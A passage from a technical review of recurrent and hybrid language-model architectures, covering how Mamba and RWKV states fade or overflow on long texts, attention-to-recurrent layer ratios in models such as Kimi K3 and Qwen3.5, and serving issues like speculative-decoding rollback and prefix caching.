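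*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) skips tokens only in channels with a long memory. It sets the cut-off for Δ so that a long text fades the state about as much as a text of the training length would. On a version of LongBench, a Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 8.4 per cent unmodified, 13.4 with DeciMamba and 17.3 with LongMamba. The comparison favours LongMamba somewhat, because Ye and colleagues chose its settings on the same benchmark. Their setting for this model also counts a channel as having a long memory if as little as $10^{-30}$ of a trace survives 2,000 tokens, which corresponds to a half-life of about 20 tokens. Much of the gain may therefore come from channels with short memories.

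Skipping tokens also leaves the state less crowded, so the success of both methods does not conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that forced forgetting helps Mamba-2 on long texts.

The methods also depend on the quality of the gates. In the question-first phonebook, the gates of critical layers have not yet separated the target from the other entries, so a filter that relies on them could discard the number the user wants. A passkey is easier to protect because it stands out from the surrounding text even when no question has been asked. In the trained 130-million-parameter model, the gate values in layer 16 marked the passkey's exact position. Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge that dropping tokens may lose critical information in harder cases.

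### A few entries that explode

On far longer texts, the state itself can break down. Lin, Xu and colleagues (*SANE*, 2026) ran an RWKV-7 model with 0.4 billion parameters on a stream of 100 million tokens, more than 24,000 times its training length of 4,096 tokens. Within the training length, most entries of the state stayed below 0.1 in size and a few reached 10 to 20. After 528,000 tokens, small groups of entries in some heads had begun to grow, and by 10 million tokens some exceeded 100, while most of the state remained small. Near 20 million tokens, the overall size of the state passed $10^{19}$ and the calculation overflowed.

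Adding new material alone cannot produce numbers this large, since 20 million writes of size 1 to the same entry would add up to only $2 \times 10^7$. The updates must also have multiplied what was already there. The proof that RWKV-7's repeated updates keep old material bounded assumes a constant removal strength, and the bound apparently does not hold over millions of tokens when the strength varies. Lin and colleagues attribute the growth to repeated writes, amplified by the updates, in a few directions where decay is too weak to offset them.

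The runaway growth resembles the failure of the 1997 LSTM on endless streams, which the forget gate fixed. RWKV-7 has both decay and targeted removal, but its state still grows out of control if the stream is long enough.

The remedy in *SANE* is a soft cap on every entry of the state, applied after every 16 tokens:

$$\tilde S = \tau \tanh(S/\tau)$$

The model computes the limit $\tau$ for each head from the text, and a preset number $\alpha$ determines how loose the limit is. With $\alpha = 5$, $\tau$ starts at about 4.5. An entry of 0.1 then barely changes, an entry of 10 becomes 4.4, and an entry of 1,000 becomes 4.5. Repeated capping also slowly shrinks the entries, and it affects large ones most. If $\tau$ stays at 4.5 and nothing rewrites the entries, an entry of 1 shrinks to about 0.33 over 4,096 tokens, while an entry of 0.1 loses 4 per cent.

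Unlike the edits to Mamba's gates, the cap required further training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned versions with and without the cap on the same 2.4 million examples. They tested each version on 11 sets of mathematics problems, from an empty state and after the 100-million-token stream. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Version | From an empty state | After 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
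| No cap | 43.9% | overflow |
| $\alpha = 1$ (tightest) | 41.5% | 37.4% |
| $\alpha = 3$ | 43.6% | 35.6% |
| $\alpha = 5$ | 43.5% | 33.5% |
| $\alpha = 6$ | 43.3% | 24.5% |
| $\alpha = 7$ | 43.9% | 18.5% |
| $\alpha = 8$ | 44.1% | 0.15% |
| $\alpha = 10$ (loosest) | 44.2% | 0.03% |

With a loose cap, the numbers stayed finite for the whole stream, but the model could no longer solve the problems. Lin and colleagues explain this by an overlap in size. Useful entries reach 5 to 20, and runaway entries pass through 10 to 50 as they grow, so a cap loose enough to spare all the useful entries also lets the runaway ones through. A very tight cap prevents that but lowers accuracy by about 2 points even on short inputs.

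The problems don't depend on the stream before them, so the test measures whether the model still works, not whether it remembers. Emptying the state before each problem would have given the scores in the middle column. Even the best capped versions lost 4 to 8 points because of what the stream had left in the state. The study also covers only one small model, and the stream was mostly mathematical text like the test problems.

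### Whether the state is too small

*Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the DeciMamba group, argues that state size is the bottleneck. The group gave Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model, lists of 15 to 160 facts and asked it for one of them. They padded every list to 1,200 tokens, so only the number of facts changed. With few facts the model was right slightly more than 80 per cent of the time, and with many it recalled only a handful. Fading with distance cannot easily explain this drop, because every list was the same length. In small Mamba models trained to recall up to 128 facts, a larger state held more facts, but none of the models recalled all 128.

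The researchers then split long texts into chunks. The model reads each chunk from an empty state, together with the question, and answers from the chunk that gives the most confident prediction. Recall on the lists no longer depended on the number of facts. On LongBench, chunking improved the overall scores of four recurrent models by 14 to 51 per cent. On the harder LongBench v2, it raised Falcon-Mamba's score from 2.8 to 27.7 per cent, but each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

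This evidence shows that facts interfere with one another, but it does not show that the state is too small to hold them. One Falcon-Mamba layer keeps 4,096 channels of 16 numbers each, or about 400 numbers for every fact in the longest list. The limit in the capacity theorems is far above that load. Without changing the state size, DeciMamba extended a model's passkey range eightfold, and enlarging the gates at ten tokens made phonebook recall almost perfect. In RWKV-7, the state failed while most of its entries were close to zero, so it is not clear that adding more entries would have helped.

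The position of the question explains much of the apparent conflict. When the question comes first, only one entry matters, and stronger gates can make it stand out from the rest. When the question comes last, as in the lists of facts, the model has to store every entry. Raising all their gates by the same factor strengthens the interference as much as the answer and fades the earliest entries faster, so stronger gates cannot help. A larger state or better-separated keys can help in that case.

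## Hybrid models in deployment

Most developers who put recurrent layers into large models build hybrids that also include a minority of attention layers. These layers can look up exact tokens, so the model doesn't rely on the recurrent state alone.

### Layer counts

The most common pattern is three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. The table uses counts from Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architecture. NVIDIA makes the Nemotron models, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI makes Kimi.

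| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Recurrent per attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 3.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | 3.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Kimi Linear | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 (sparse) | 2.9 |

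Moonshot released the weights of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the main change to attention is in the 24 attention layers. Each of these layers attends to every earlier token in K3, while in K3.1 Pro a learned index selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, about 0.2 per cent of a million-token text. The other tokens stay in the cache and can be selected at the next step.

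*ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) also lists Qwen3.8, from August 2026, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, among the hybrids in production.

According to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of the model-serving program SGLang, K3's forget gates have a floor of $e^{-5}$ on the retention factor, so a single token can reduce a channel to 0.67 per cent of its old value. RWKV-7's floor serves much the same purpose but is much higher, at 54.5 per cent.

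K3 has no position encoding because its gates provide position information, as they can in the Forgetting Transformer. The attention layers may also help the gates, since an attention layer may copy exact earlier text into the input of a recurrent layer above it.

### Kimi Linear against full attention

Release announcements can't show what the recurrent layers contribute. Kimi (2026) credits K3 with about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of its predecessor, K2, but that figure also reflects changes to other parts of the network, the training recipe and the data. Raschka raises the same problem with speed claims for other hybrids.

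Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a much fairer comparison in *Kimi Linear*. They trained a full-attention model, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and a Kimi Delta Attention hybrid on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Each model had 48 billion parameters and used 3 billion of them for each token. The table gives scores on five of the eight long-text tests, which used 128,000-token inputs, and the average of all eight.

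| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear with rotary encoding | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MRCR (telling similar passages apart) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA (finding code) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Frames (combining several sources) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

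Kimi Linear had the highest average, although three quarters of its layers keep no exact record of the text. Its lead came mostly from retrieval tests, and full attention scored slightly higher on LongBench v2 and Frames. The lead also depended on how the model represented position, since adding rotary encoding to Kimi Linear's attention layers lowered its score by 2.7 points, more than its advantage over full attention. The trial therefore supports hybrids whose gates carry position, but it is weak evidence that a recurrent state retains information better than a cache.

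Kimi Linear also did better on short texts. For example, it scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, compared with 47.2 for full attention. Moonshot was testing its own design, but it published the trained weights.

To choose the ratio of recurrent to attention layers, Zhang and colleagues trained small 16-layer models. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.77 with full attention only, 5.66 with one recurrent layer per attention layer, 5.65 with three, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. The differences are small, and perplexity is a poor measure of exact recall.

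### Seventy-two small models

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured recall directly. The researchers trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, using six kinds of recurrent layer in several mixes with attention. The smaller models recalled too little to compare. The table gives average RULER scores, in per cent, for four of the six kinds. Gated linear attention computes a separate decay factor for each channel from the text. HGRN2 does the same, but scales each write by one minus that factor, as a GRU does.

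| Recurrent layers per attention layer | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | HGRN2 | Gated linear attention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention layers | 32.0 | 35.6 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| 24 | 41.7 | 34.1 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 33.8 |
| 12 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 34.0 |
| 6 | 37.1 | 42.5 | 43.4 | 33.0 | 39.0 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 39.5 | 33.2 | 39.7 |

The transformer scored 42.3 on recall. Gated DeltaNet and HGRN2 reached that level with one attention layer for every six recurrent ones, and DeltaNet with one for every three. Average accuracy on ordinary language tests stayed between 47.2 and 48.0 per cent at every mix. In Wang and colleagues' results, average recall rises only from 33.8 to 39.7 between the 24:1 and 3:1 mixes, although they write that it nearly doubles. The large gain in recall comes from adding any attention layers at all to a recurrent model.

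The type of gate still matters in a hybrid. Gated linear attention never reached the transformer's score, and RetNet, whose decay rate is fixed after training, had almost no recall in any mix. RetNet's result is odd because its hybrids contain the same kind of attention layer as the others and could in principle look the answer up. The recurrent layers must contribute something necessary for the lookup, but Wang and colleagues didn't test individual components to identify it. It is also unclear whether the result holds for large models. Ling 2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, uses seven layers of Lightning Attention for each attention layer, and Wang and colleagues class Lightning Attention with RetNet.

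Small differences in the table mean little. DeltaNet scored 41.7 with very few attention layers, 35.2 with twice as many and 42.6 with eight times as many, which looks like variation between training runs. The transformer is a weak baseline, since it returned a single planted value 56 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the best Gated DeltaNet hybrid. All the models had a context window of only 2,048 tokens.

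### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax instead moved away from a hybrid design. Its MiniMax-Text-01 interleaved Lightning Attention with full attention, but its later M2 uses full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, the head of pre-training, explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

In small experiments, the hybrid matched full attention on the standard benchmarks, including LongBench. At a larger scale, it was clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several pieces of information. MiniMax built a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but Sun doubted that the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model. The hybrid was meant to save computing power, and checking this would have taken a great deal of it.

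Sun gives no figures for the deficit. MiniMax's hybrid had a fixed decay, according to Wang and colleagues, and only about one attention layer for every six or seven recurrent ones. Both differences from Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 probably hurt its recall, so MiniMax's experience is weak evidence against gated hybrids with more attention. But the warning about benchmarks applies to those hybrids too. Detecting a similar deficit in K3 would require comparing it with a full-attention model of the same size and training, which would be extremely expensive to build.

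MiniMax did publish figures for another hybrid, which replaced some of the full attention with sliding windows. These come from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the input | 60.0 | 45.0 |
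| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The losses were concentrated in long inputs. LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025), a blog post based on MiniMax's account, reports that all the variants did extremely poorly on agent tasks, but the published scores are more mixed. MiniMax also started the experiment from a model it had partly trained with full attention. According to Sun, the heads that retrieve and copy earlier text had already formed, and further training could hardly change them. A hybrid trained from scratch might have done better.

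Sun's remaining objections were about engineering. Recurrent states were more sensitive to low-precision storage, and it was unclear how to combine them with two techniques that make commercial models cheaper to run, prefix caching (reusing work on repeated text) and speculative decoding (guessing several tokens ahead). Sun thought all three problems looked solvable. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that MiniMax chose sparse attention for its next model, M3.

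### Memory and speed for each user

A hybrid needs much less memory for a long conversation than a model with attention in every layer. According to SGLang's figures, K3 served on eight GPUs uses 27 KB per token on each GPU for its 24 attention layers and a fixed 54 MB for its 69 recurrent layers. At a million tokens, that comes to about 27 GB per GPU. If all 93 layers used the same kind of attention, it would be 105 GB.

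The recurrent state takes as much memory as 2,000 tokens of K3's cache, so a short chat takes up memory that it barely uses. In a million-token conversation, the state is 0.2 per cent of the total. The cache, which keeps an exact record, accounts for nearly all the memory and still grows with every token, but about four times more slowly.

Hybrid models are faster mainly on long inputs. Kimi Linear processed inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as its full-attention counterpart, but it was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. At a million tokens, it could also generate text up to 6 times as fast.

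At medium context lengths, the recurrent layers can be the slower part. Liou and colleagues measured Nemotron 3 Super while it served 256 conversations at once. For each token, each of the 40 Mamba-2 layers reads a 4 MiB state and writes it back, which moves 320 MiB per conversation. The 8 attention layers only read their caches, which reach 4 MiB each at about 8,000 tokens, so they move less data than the recurrent layers until the conversation reaches about 80,000 tokens. In practice, the recurrent layers took the most time up to about 100,000 tokens.

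### Undoing the last few tokens

A server often has to discard tokens that the model has already processed. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the third of four is wrong, the large model has to restore its memory to what it was after the second.

An attention layer can discard rejected tokens by ignoring the last entries in its cache, but a recurrent layer has already folded them into its state. In principle, a Mamba-2 layer could reverse an update by subtracting the token's write and dividing by the retention factor, but dividing by a factor of 0.01 would make rounding errors 100 times as large. A full-strength delta-rule update can't be reversed because it erases the old value under its key. The serving program vLLM therefore stores a copy of the whole state for every drafted token, which uses memory and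 slows the check.

ReplaySSM delays the folding. It keeps an older copy of the state, $S_0$, and a short list of what each token since then would have done to it. For Mamba-2, the state after $h$ more tokens is

$$S_h = R(0,h)\,S_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{h} R(j,h)\, v_j k_j^\top$$

where $R(j,h)$ is again the retained fraction. The layer can compute its output from $S_0$ and the list without storing $S_h$. To reject a token, it drops that token from the list.

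Suppose the stored state is a single number, 5. The first new token has a retention factor of 0.5 and writes 1, and the second has a factor of 0.9 and writes 2. The state after both is $0.45 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 1 + 2 = 5.15$. If the large model rejects the second token, the layer drops it and gets $0.5 \times 5 + 1 = 3.5$, the state after the first token alone. In the tests, the layer updated the stored state about every 16 tokens.

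The method leaves the outputs unchanged apart from tiny rounding differences, so it doesn't change what the model forgets. It also can't go back further than the stored copy. In ordinary decoding, it made four hybrids 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast when serving 256 conversations at once, but made little difference when serving one. With speculative decoding and 512 conversations, two models with about 120 billion parameters generated 1.85 and 2.10 times as many tokens per second as with vLLM's copies.

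The method also reduces the damage from low-precision storage, one of Sun's concerns. Rounding the state to save memory introduces errors that carry into later updates and accumulate as the text grows. When Liou and colleagues stored the state at 4 bits per number, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell by an average of 13.1 points across the four models. It fell by 2.4 points when they used the 4-bit copy only for outputs and kept a separate 16-bit copy for updates. In Nemotron 3 Super, the single 4-bit copy lowered accuracy by 2 points or less on the questions with shorter answers and by 21 to 28 points on those with longer ones.

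### Going back to an earlier turn

When a user edits an earlier message or an agent goes back to try another approach, the new request begins with the same text as the old one. Prefix caching stores the model's memory of this shared text so that the server doesn't have to process it again. Kimi reports a cache hit rate above 90 per cent in coding work, and it charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached text instead of $3.00.

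An attention cache can be cut at any token, but a recurrent state is reusable only if it covers exactly the shared tokens, which *Marconi* (2024) calls "all or nothing" reuse. SGLang saves read-only copies of the state at certain points and gives each new request its own duplicate. For Qwen3.5-4B, one copy takes up about 49 MiB, so by default SGLang saves one only every 8,192 tokens while processing a long input, plus a few at other useful points. If a conversation branches between two copies, the model has to reprocess the text after the earlier one.

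In *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) keep the whole attention cache but, instead of saving recurrent states, save the recurrent layers' inputs for 4 of every 64 tokens. To resume at some point, the recurrent layers start from an empty state and process only the latest saved inputs. This also tests how much a deployed hybrid depends on its older recurrent memory. The table gives the average RULER score as a percentage of the same model's score when it reads everything.

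| Model | 16 saved inputs, from the last 256 tokens | 128, from the last 2,048 | 512, from the last 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.2 | 99.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.4 | 100 | not tested |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 83.7 | 89.2 | 91.4 |

The Qwen models lost almost nothing when their recurrent layers restarted from 128 tokens, even though the texts were thousands of tokens long. This suggests that these models get distant facts almost entirely from the attention cache, and that their recurrent layers mainly handle recent text.

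The test can't rule out that some older recurrent memory remains. The model computed the attention cache and the saved inputs while its original state was intact, so information from that state may have passed into them. The results also don't cover every use. *FrontierReplay* (2026), which presents a newer method that restores the exact state, warns that approximate methods like this one change a model's outputs on long texts.

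OLMo-Hybrid uses its older state. On a task that required tracking variables through 16,000 tokens, it kept 38.5 per cent of its normal score with 16 saved inputs and 91.8 per cent with 512, while Qwen3.5-4B kept its full score with 16. Comparing the released models can't identify the cause of this difference, because they also differ in size and training data. Testing Kimi Linear and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid that shares its recipe in the same way would show whether the type of gate affects how much a hybrid relies on its state.
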